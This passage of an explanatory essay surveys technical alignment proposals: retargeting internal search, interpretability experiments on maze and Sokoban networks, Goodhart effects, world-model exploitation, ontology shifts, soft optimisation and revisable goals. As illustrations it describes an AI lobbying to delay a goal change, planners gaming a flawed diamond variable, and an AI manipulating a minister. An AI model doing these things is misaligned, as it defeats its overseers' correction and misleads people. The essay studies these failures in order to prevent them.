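The edit also has to be made after the AI understands flourishing but before it is both willing and able to resist the change. Byrnes hoped that such a period would exist and that keeping the AI in a closed environment would help.

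He called the plan mediocre. He had no strong reason to believe either that it would produce a good future or that it would fail, and he could not control how the AI would interpret "flourishing" as it learned more. But it was the least bad plan he knew of, and roughly what he would propose if somebody published a dangerous brain-like algorithm the next day.

### Do capable AIs have a search to retarget?

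Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems we care about would contain the search that Wentworth's recipe needs. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he called the idea that they would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with fairly weak arguments behind it. Search also takes a lot of computation. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it comes up with. If all ten are plans for winning a chess game, having the AI pick the one that is best for diamonds makes little difference.

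Wentworth replied that search need not mean guessing and checking. A standard path-finding method called A* decides which square of a maze to explore next by calculating

$$f(n) = d(n) + h(n)$$

for each square $n$ within reach. The distance already travelled is $d$, and $h$ is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance still to go. One common choice for $h$ is the straight-line distance to the exit, which is how far it would be if there were no walls. If the exit is three squares east and four north, $h$ is 5. If somebody moves the exit to six east and eight north, $h$ becomes 10, and the rule for calculating it stays the same. Wentworth thought that many heuristics were like this one, in that they depend on the environment and not on the goal.

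Shah answered that an AI built around a single goal would have no reason to stick to such general heuristics, because training would reward any shortcut that served that goal. He asked whether Wentworth thought anyone could retarget an adult human, even if they fully understood the brain and could edit it. Shah expected that they couldn't. Wentworth thought they basically could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He argued that people take on arbitrary new tasks all the time, so something in them must accept new goals. His example was a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

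Shah objected that some other part of the person then chooses the tasks, and that designers would have to cut that part out. Wentworth answered that they need to change only the outermost goal. His follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), uses the example of driving from Los Angeles to Seattle. A planner might first look for a route to Sacramento, using the same method on a smaller problem. Designers would replace Seattle and leave the planner to choose its own stops.

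Shah accepted that a trained AI could plausibly work like that, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with very specialised heuristics for judging who is winning. Somebody could make it maximise its number of pawns instead, but those heuristics would then be of little use, and it would have to recalculate its endgame tables. The commenter thought a retargeted AI could not compete with one still pursuing its original goal, because specialised heuristics make an enormous difference, like that between random sorting and quicksort, a fast sorting method. Sorting ten items by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 25 comparisons.

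That comparison partly supports Wentworth, since quicksort will also sort in reverse order if someone flips the comparison rule. Stockfish is a better example for the sceptics. One reply was that an AI as specialised as Stockfish would not be an AGI. That is true, but an AGI could still be far better at some goals than others.

In 2026, a commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's latest research plan raised the more basic objection that values are spread messily through a whole mind. The commenter imagined trying to edit a person so that they would devote their life to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was then unsolved, and afterwards print the proof on every planet in the galaxy. Making number theory feel wonderful would probably just make the person keen on it for a while. A false memory of a solemn promise would not work either, because hardly anyone could keep such a promise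 when it conflicted with everything else they cared about.

The commenter allowed that a century of research might let someone make a person work on a maths problem for ten minutes, after which the person's habits, principles and friendships would take over again. Wentworth's colleague accepts new tasks, but that doesn't mean his mind has one place where an editor could write a new purpose for his life.

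This objection also applies to Byrnes's plan, since making number theory feel wonderful is much the same as raising the value of a concept. Byrnes would also reset the AI's other values, which would at least leave it with fewer competing motives. The objection is weaker against a hand-written planner, because its designers decide where the goal goes.

### A maze and a puzzle game

Some experiments on small networks bear on this dispute. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of 5,000 mazes, compared with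 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. So even this simple network had two aims, and the situation affected which one it followed.

Mini and colleagues looked at 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through the network and found that 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. They then chose a different square and raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at the matching point in one of those 11 grids. The network often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

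The control was only partial. For each target square, the researchers averaged the network's probability of making the right move at each step of the path there. On small mazes, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

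The experiment is weaker evidence that a goal can be replaced than it looks. The edit seems to have made the network act as though the cheese were somewhere else. In a utility maximiser, that would change the world-model but not the goal. Replacing the goal would mean making the network pursue something other than cheese.

Researchers have found something more like planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks had no built-in planner or world-model and learned to choose moves only by trial and error. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicted a network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave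 it more time to compute.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read which way the player would step onto each square and which way a box would leave it. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the plan to make the network take the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level that way, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

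| Layer edited | Player's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the network did use the plan that the probes had read. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network builds its plan. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold the planned paths. Clearing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The researchers also found the weights that extend a path square by square. Strengthening those weights enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

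They call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That supports Wentworth, because ordinary training produced a search that nobody designed. But the way the search works also partly supports Shah. Training gave the network a small penalty for every step, and a planner with a separate goal could have stored that penalty in its scores. Instead, the network tends to take short routes because a short path from box to target connects sooner.

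The goal of reaching the targets is also built into the search. Some weights start paths at target squares, and other signals stop paths from running past them. An editor could perhaps make an ordinary square look like a target to the network, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. But making the network line up its boxes along a wall would probably mean changing several parts of the search. The edits in the table changed how the boxes reached their targets, but not the goal itself.

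### Planning in language models

Language models are much closer to the leading AIs of 2026, but the evidence that they plan internally is patchier. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a strict test, under which a model plans only if it represents a word it has not yet reached, and that representation both causes it to produce the word and shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits. A probe that can predict a later word is not enough to show planning, since it could do the same for a model that simply counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

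Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model continued "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already represent "accountant". The largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen also found internal features for the planned word. Switching these features off made models fail to write "an", and making them five times as strong often corrected models that had failed.

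Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 opening lines, and at the end of each line they weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models were not planning the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning abilities develop task by task, without a single underlying mechanism.

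Larger models seem to plan further ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) measures how much better a probe can predict the coming rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. A probe alone would not satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. They point to better evidence from earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which editing the planned rhyme changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it.

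Two models of similar size can also do the same task differently. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), editing the activations at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers who learn to redirect one model's plans might have to work out a new method for the next.

This evidence gives Wentworth's recipe little support so far. A planned word is a very short-term goal, and a model with a separate mechanism for each kind of plan has no single goal to replace. But most of these models are small, and they were tested only on what they do without writing out their reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning encourages planning more strongly, because the model must continue from the results of its own choices. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to train agents.

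### Agents built on language models

The leading agents of 2026 are language models that work in a loop. The model reads an instruction, writes out some reasoning, uses a tool such as a web browser, reads the result and continues. The same weights hold what it has learned about the world and determine what it does next, so the design has no separate world-model or planner. A planner could still have formed inside the model, as one did in the Sokoban network. Whether modern agents internally optimise a goal is "unresolved", according to Taufeeque and colleagues.

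These agents are easy to retarget in the sense that anybody can type a new instruction. But as with Wentworth's colleague taking on another task, this changes only the task. Training has already determined how the agent interprets the instruction, what else it cares about and when it will refuse. To replace those things as well, researchers would have to find whatever functions as the outermost goal, which may be scattered through the network.

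Byrnes's plan does not fit language-model agents well either, because it needs a part that assigns a value to every thought and that the AI consults when it acts. A typical language-model agent has no such part. Byrnes guessed in 2023 that language models would level off before they became dangerous and that other designs would overtake them, which hasn't happened so far. He also thought his plan could become relevant if developers went far enough in building reinforcement-learning agents out of language models.

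The two ways of reusing a world-model are more promising, because developers can use the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At that stage, a language model has learned mostly to predict text, so it is more like a world-model than the finished agent is. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for building stand-alone world-models, is cautiously optimistic that a powerful one could be "inert", with no agent built on it. It also warns that anything optimised strongly enough to be useful is inherently dangerous. Another problem is that a language model predicts what people would write about a vault, which may differ from what happens in it.

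Designers could train a new policy on those predictions, though as usual it would be uncertain what the policy would learn to pursue. Or they could write a program that prompts the language model for possible plans, has it predict the outcome of each, and scores the outcomes with the diamond variable. This arrangement doesn't require a retargetable search inside the model, so it is probably the easiest of the four to try today. But Shah's point about where plans come from applies here too. The program can choose only among the plans the language model generates, and any unwanted aims in the model could influence all of them.

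Ruthenis also listed the more modest option of keeping the agent whole and fine-tuning it, using the variable to supply a better reward. Developers could do this with any agent whose activations they can read, however its planning works. But this would bring back the ordinary training that the proposal was meant to avoid.

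## Would the goal hold up under strong optimisation and further learning?

Suppose designers have found a variable in the world-model that represents diamonds and built a planner that pursues it. In tests, the variable misjudged only one vault in 10,000, where it mistook a very good fake for a diamond. A jeweller who used the variable to check stones would rarely be misled, because such fakes rarely come up. But a planner that compares a million plans might find about 100 that end in a vault the variable misjudges. Some of those could score higher than any plan that protects the real diamond, since a fake is easier to keep safe once robbers have taken the real one. If so, the planner would choose a fake every time, because it searches for the highest score, including scores that come from the variable's mistakes.

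### The best-looking plan

Even small, unbiased errors cause some trouble. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the planner's estimates have random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is probably one with a large error in its favour.

| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
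| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions and gave it its name. The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with what you knew beforehand. If true values vary around 0 with variance $\tau^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and follow a bell curve too, the corrected estimate is

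$$\hat{v} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, v$$

When the two variances are equal, this halves every estimate. The estimate for the chosen plan is then no longer too high on average, but the planner still picks the same plan, because halving all the estimates doesn't change their order.

The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. The box labelled 60 is therefore a worse choice than the box labelled 50.

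To apply this to diamonds, the planner would need information about which kinds of plan tend to end in a convincing fake. Designers who had that information could probably have improved the variable in the first place.

The optimiser's curse is fairly mild on its own. Real plans differ in value, and when the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, a plan with a higher estimate is still better on average, so searching harder still helps. For example, if the correction is to halve every estimate, a plan that looks worth 6 is worth 3 on average, and one that looks worth 8 is worth 4.

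### Rare but enormous errors

Searching harder may stop paying when a few errors are enormous. Goodhart's law says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the measure as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is the true value and $\xi$ is the error, and showed that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

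Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ above 1. Then one plan in 100 has an error of more than 10, but fewer than one in a billion billion has a true value of 9 or more. A score above 10 is therefore almost certainly due to error, and is very little evidence of whether the plan is good.

Errors like these are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then

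$$\lim_{m \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[G \mid M \ge m] = \mathbb{E}[G]$$

As the planner requires higher and higher scores, the average true value of the plans that qualify falls back to the average for plans chosen at random. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring, but the futures a planner evaluates could vary much more than a chatbot's answers.

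For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the true value have a correlation of $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ of the options can be counterproductive. Even a correlation of 0.99 allows you to select only the top 14%, and you would need 0.99995 to select the top 1%. By the same formula, a planner that picks one plan in a million would need a correlation within a trillionth of 1, which is far closer to 1 than any test of a concept could establish.

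The errors in a diamond variable also probably depend on the true value, since most of them occur when the diamond is missing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works through an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. Raising the required score then drives the true value towards its minimum. For one setting of the paper's formula, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter. Similarly, a machine whose goal is a vault full of diamonds might end up with none if it could get the highest score by filling the vault with fakes, which would leave no room for real ones.

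Dependence isn't always so harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the true value keeps rising with the score when the true values and errors both follow bell curves and the true values vary more than the errors.

### Plans that exploit the world-model

Even a perfect diamond variable would not help if the planner applied it to false predictions. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes an agent trained inside a learned model of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent learned to move in a way that made the model's fireballs fizzle out as they formed. Agents trained in one version of the model usually got a perfect score there but did worse than random play in the real game.

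Newer models have the same weakness. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), an agent learned a ten-hero battle game inside a model. At its best, it won about a third of its real games on one side of the map, but its results then collapsed because it was learning to stop fighting. The numbers of kills and deaths in real games tracked this collapse closely, with correlations above 0.8, but nothing the researchers measured inside the model did, including the agent's reward and how often its hero died.

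The planner looks for unusual sequences of actions that lead to situations that were rare or absent in the model's training. The model's prediction errors are larger there, and they accumulate with every step. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes trying out the planner's action sequences and retraining the model on what happens. This works in a simulator, but with an AGI, some of the plans that most need checking would be too dangerous to try.

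Cruder restrictions help less than one might hope. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often planners choose plans that look good only because the world-model is wrong. In one setting, clipping the planner's actions reduced the rate from 52% to 37%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one way of acting ranks above another in the model but below it in the real world. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large set of ways to act. This definition is easy to meet, since the two ways of acting might be almost equally good. For a more relaxed definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan without exploiting its model. Designers could keep an agent within that limit, but much of what people would want from an AGI is long-term planning.

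Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that any powerful agent with an imperfect world-model needs to estimate how uncertain its predictions are and discount the utility of uncertain plans. Otherwise it has an incentive to find the weak parts of its model and exploit them. A simple version would be

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the plan's utility and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose moving the diamond to a better vault has an expected utility of 8.28 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while some bizarre plan has 9.9 and 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 8.08 and 6.9, so the machine moves the diamond.

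The discount works only if the agent can tell where its model is unreliable. Researchers often train several models and use the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. If the models all learned from the same data and all classify the same fake as a diamond, they will agree and the discount will be zero.

The discount can also have side effects. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, points out that a penalty on uncertainty gives the agent a reason both to gather information and to pressure the people around it to become more predictable. Road signs also make people more predictable, but an AGI might apply enough pressure to threaten people's freedom or dignity.

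### When physics changes the meaning of "diamond"

An AGI will also keep learning, and its goal may no longer fit what it learns. Suppose designers define a diamond as a crystal of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, while atoms are the smallest things in the AI's model. The AI then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons and neutrons and may have no variable for atoms. Until somebody or something translates the goal, the AI can't score its plans. A change in an AI's concepts that leaves its old goal without a clear meaning is called an ontology shift.

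*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes an automatic translation. For each state $s$ of the new model, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $o$ of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

If you use the map to translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there and translate that result back, you should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also agree. A program adjusts this map and a second map, from the old model to the new one, to make the total disagreement as small as it can.

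De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. The program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent's new goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

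That goal was easy to translate because the end of the corridor in the old model is also an end in the new one. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. Nobody chose the 0.5, which comes only from how the two models fit together. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The program also found several different maps from different random starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs.

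For diamonds, the translation would probably go well in ordinary cases. The AI learns that every carbon nucleus has six protons, usually with six or seven neutrons. Both kinds form the same bonds, so a map that preserves predictions should match both to the old carbon atom. Carbon-14, with eight neutrons, is harder because it bonds in the same way but decays into nitrogen over thousands of years. The old goal doesn't specify whether a crystal of it is a diamond, or when it would stop being one. Knowing nuclear physics would also let the AI consider making carbon from other matter, as stars do by fusing helium, when before it could only look for carbon.

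A natural latent would preserve part of the goal through such a change. If "diamond" is a natural latent between two chunks of a stone, the translation theorem implies that the new model still contains the information about whether the stone is a diamond, as long as it makes the same predictions about the chunks. A model that includes nuclear physics should approximately meet this condition, because nuclear physics changes few predictions about everyday stones. But the theorem does not connect the goal to the right variable in the new model, so people or a program would have to find "diamond" again. The theorem also does not cover situations where the old and new models disagree, which are often the reason the AI changed its model.

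### Advice or manipulation?

An AI's concept can also become unclear when the AI considers a new kind of plan, even if its model of physics stays the same. Byrnes considers this a central difficulty. His examples are the difference between advising a person and manipulating them, and between an inventive solution and one that cheats the scoring. He doubts that knowing how a world-model stores its contents would teach researchers much about such distinctions. This challenges Ruthenis's hope of decoding a whole world-model through its format, because finding the concept of advice would not tell researchers how it should apply to plans no one has considered.

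An AI that wants a minister to approve a laboratory might know 1,000 true and relevant facts, and be able to predict which ten, in which order, would make this minister say yes. Presenting those ten resembles advice because they are all true, but it also resembles manipulation because the AI would have found another ten if it had wanted the minister to say no. Human advisers rarely have this much control, so the way we use the words "advice" and "manipulation" doesn't settle which one this is. If the AI's goal merely forbids manipulation, the planner gains from any plan that its concept of manipulation fails to cover.

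Designers can't easily keep such plans from arising either. Byrnes observes that an algorithm that can learn about cars by looking at a street will learn about people the same way. Even an AI whose only goal is to design a better solar cell could do so faster with more money and equipment, so its best plan will often include persuading people to provide them.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes now says he doesn't know how to make a complicated idea, such as what an idealised version of us would want, the sole aim of an AI that optimises ruthlessly. He thinks the target would have to be simple, concrete, tied to some immediate check or related to people's feelings. Diamonds might qualify, but he knows of no such target that would be safe and also meaningfully help to protect people from other dangerous AIs. For instance, an AI that wanted people to be pleased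 with its safety plan in the short term would aim to convince them rather than to be correct.

Simple targets also leave things out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that when a goal depends on only some of the variables a maximiser can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose the machine that guards the diamond controls a town's electricity. Each extra unit of power makes the vault slightly safer, and the goal does not include keeping the hospital's lights on. The machine gives all the power to the vault, even if the last unit reduces the risk of theft by only one in a billion. This would happen even if the diamond variable and the world-model were perfect.

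*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that simple measures of value inevitably omit many unstated constraints. This is a serious problem for tailcalled's hope that a small set of commonsense variables would be enough. A small set may be enough for a modest task, but a strong planner's goal would need to include everything people would mind losing.

### Optimising less

These failures come partly from searching so hard for the highest score, so several researchers have proposed agents that don't. One design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the top-scoring share of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous. An agent that picks from the top 1% can raise the risk at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan has a high score.

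The guarantee holds however wrong the diamond variable is, so the variable could be much less reliable. But the agent gives up the best plans, and it needs a supply of ordinary plans, which may not exist for a task nobody has done. The risk also builds up over many decisions. If 10,000 separate decisions each carry a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

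Limited optimisation also does not guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues' theorem applies to an agent that picks at random from all plans scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is very high, that agent does no better than one that ignores the scores.

Aspiration-based agents aim for a target instead of maximising a quantity. The designers might ask for an expected total of five diamonds, which the agent can achieve if its worst plan yields fewer than five and its best yields more. A carelessly designed agent could toss a coin between a plan for ten diamonds and a plan for none, so it would still use extreme plans. A better design mixes actions that come out slightly above and slightly below the target. Many plans will meet the target, so the agent can choose one that also changes little else in the world. The designers could measure such changes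 without having a concept for everything people value, which would help with Russell's problem.

If the agent aims for five diamonds instead of as many as possible, a plan that the diamond variable wrongly scores at a million is no longer attractive, because it overshoots the target. However, five fakes would satisfy the goal as well as five diamonds, so designers still have to find the right variable. The agent also gives up any diamonds beyond the target, and the proof that it hits the target assumes that its world-model predicts correctly.

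Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine soft optimisation with a target that depends less on human concepts. Their AI tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without learning what those goals are. It measures one person's power in bits:

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V(g)^2$$

Here $V(g)$ is the person's chance of achieving a possible goal $g$ if they try. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. If they must choose between two coin tosses with four different possible results, they can achieve any one of those results with a chance of only one half, so they have $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits. The AI therefore prefers to give people options they can rely on.

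Each person then contributes $-2^{-W}$ to the AI's score. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers the score by 0.5, while raising another from 1 bit, however far, adds less than 0.5. So the AI can never raise its score by taking away one person's last choice to give more power to someone who already has a choice. It also picks actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, instead of always taking the best one.

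This measure of people's power depends mostly on what leads to what in the world-model. Heitzig and Potham say that the only parts with much human meaning are those describing people's habits, norms and expectations of each other. Designers would therefore have less to interpret than if the goal were human flourishing, but they would still have to find the people in the model and decide who counts as a person. Someone could also have plenty of power by this measure and still lead a miserable life.

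Designers could also choose goals that limit the damage from any one error. If the diamond's utility is capped at 10, no mistake can make a plan look a thousand times better than one that secures a real diamond. But the machine would still prefer a fake that was slightly safer than the real stone, and would still take the hospital's electricity. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal. If the AI has several variables that each roughly match "diamond", the score could be the lowest of them, so a fake would have to score highly on every one. This requires more interpretability work, and helps only to the extent that the variables are wrong in different cases.

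Byrnes would rather combine goals about the future with motives about how the AI acts, such as honesty and sincere helpfulness. He hopes to produce these motives through rewards in training. This needs much less interpretability, but it brings back the uncertainty about what training will instil. He also worries that the AI's desires about the future might eventually override these motives.

### Goals that people can revise

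If designers expect to get the goal wrong, they can try to keep the ability to change it. A maximiser would normally resist, because it would do worse by its old goal if it were given a new one. Holtman illustrates this with an AI that runs a car factory. It can build ten cars at each step, and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people decide to stop petrol production and press a button that makes each new petrol car worth −2.

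The AI can lobby to delay the button press, though it builds one fewer petrol car in each step it spends lobbying. Suppose two rounds of lobbying delay the press by one step. The AI loses 4 by lobbying, but the extra step of petrol production earns it 20 instead of the 10 it would get from electric cars. So it lobbies, and when it is powerful enough, people never press the button.

The solution is to compensate the AI for the change. In his 2020 paper, Holtman gives it a one-off reward when people replace the old goal $p$ with a new goal $i$:

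$$V_p - V_i$$

When the AI's goal changes, Holtman's design adds a correction equal to the total the AI could have expected under the old goal minus what it can now expect under the new one. The AI then expects the same total either way, so it has no reason to lobby for or against the change. In the simulations it stopped lobbying, however much power it had. Holtman also proves that under certain assumptions the AI always acts as though its present goal will never change.

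That property has a drawback. An AI that plans as though its goal will never change may dismantle equipment that only a later goal would need, take the input terminal apart for its components, or build other AIs that have no such terminal. Holtman lists further measures against some of these failures and considers others much harder to prevent. People also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, and he warns that they may not survive the discovery of some loopholes.

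Revisable goals would let designers start with an imperfect diamond variable and replace it when they found a better one. Each new version would still have to refer to something in the AI's current world-model, so designers would have to keep interpreting that model for as long as the AI kept learning. If a fake diamond satisfied the variable and also fooled people, nobody would know that the goal needed changing.

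## Can a world-model be built to be readable from the start?

People who decode a finished network may have to start again whenever it learns something that changes its concepts. They could avoid much of this work if the AI stored what it learned in a form people can already read, such as computer code. The designers of the vault's AI could then find the definition of a diamond in a file and refer to it in the goal. Nobody can write such a file by hand for the whole world, so a machine would have to write most of it.

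### Ruthenis's plan

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that a world-model would probably have a single format, and in 2025 set out a plan for producing a world-model in a format people can read. *Research Agenda* describes a process that would take in a large body of data and produce a world-model in a symbolic language. Reading the result would be hard, like learning a vast codebase and a new branch of physics at once, but people know how to do that kind of work.

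Ruthenis wants this model to be a source of knowledge, without a goal of its own. He doubts that researchers will solve the full problem of aligning AGI in time, so he wants people to be able to consult the model for a solution. They might learn from it how to interpret neural networks, make adults more intelligent or align an AGI. A utility maximiser would need the same kind of model with a planner attached, but he hopes to avoid building an agent at all.

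Ruthenis thinks a readable model is possible because people already have one. We can keep only a few things in mind at a time, yet we understand bodies, economies and large programs, because we understand the parts separately and then the whole in terms of the parts. We also reason from the whole down to the parts. To predict how a foreign crisis will affect a friend's job, you might work out what it does to the economy, then to the friend's employer, then to the friend's position, and ignore every other company. Each step is simple once you have taken the ones before it. Like Wentworth, Ruthenis takes this success as a sign that the world itself is structured this way.

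That is good evidence about the parts of the world we understand, but weaker evidence about the rest. People recognise faces without being able to explain how. Ruthenis accepts that we may be able to access some of our knowledge only through intuition, but thinks a model as understandable to us as our own world-model would be good enough.

### Why a short description might be readable

Ruthenis would find the structure by compression. Suppose you want to store a huge collection of text in as few bits as possible. You could repeat the general facts about trees wherever a tree comes up, but it takes less space to store them once and refer back to them. A good enough compressor should therefore discover general concepts and arrange them in a hierarchy, with no fact stored twice. The usual measure of success is the total length

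$$L = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of the data once you have the model. If the concept of a tree takes 2,000 bits to define and saves 3 bits at each of 1,000 mentions, adding it shortens the total by 1,000 bits. With only 500 mentions, it would not be worth defining.

He would measure the model's length in the programming language Python. This makes neural networks long, because a network in Python is a short program followed by a long list of numerical weights. At 16 bits each, 100 million weights take up 200 megabytes. If a shorter definition made of meaningful steps exists, compression would replace the network with it.

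The compressor might also find Python clumsy and invent a language of its own. A standard theorem limits the cost of translating back:

$$K_{\text{Python}}(x) \le K_{\text{other}}(x) + c$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$, and $c$ is the length of a Python program that interprets the other language. $c$ doesn't depend on the size of the world-model. The file would therefore contain a definition of the new language in terms people know. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, much like the ideas that might have led mathematicians to discover the language themselves. A reader could pick any term, trace it back to ordinary Python and then work forwards again.

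The theorem guarantees that a definition of fixed length exists, but not that anyone could understand it. When programmers compete to write the shortest possible program, their code is notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty and thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. A worse problem would arise if the shortest description of something like the appearance of human faces were a long table of numbers, because the compressor would then keep the table.

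Earlier attempts to build AI out of explicit symbols lost out to neural networks. Ruthenis argues that this happened because searching through symbolic structures for the right one is very hard, and changes that make the search easier lead back to something like a neural network. He therefore requires only the finished product to be symbolic, and leaves open how it is produced. He divides the remaining work into three problems.

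| Problem | What it involves | His assessment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | Getting from a cell's molecules to the cell | Well-developed theory, highly tractable |
| "Truesight" | Recognising a known thing in unfamiliar data | Understood conceptually, not yet formalised |
| Dataset-assembly | Cutting raw data into comparable samples | Barely started |

Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents addresses abstraction-learning. It assumes many samples of the same structure, as if every photograph had a tree in the same place. But in real data, a news site's front page covers different things each day, and the same cells in your eye respond to different objects when you turn your head. The process must therefore recognise a tree wherever it appears, but it needs examples to learn what a tree is and can't find them without already knowing. Dataset-assembly is supposed to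 solve this problem. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for it, so good progress on abstraction-learning is weak evidence that the whole plan will work.

### Could the process work without an agent?

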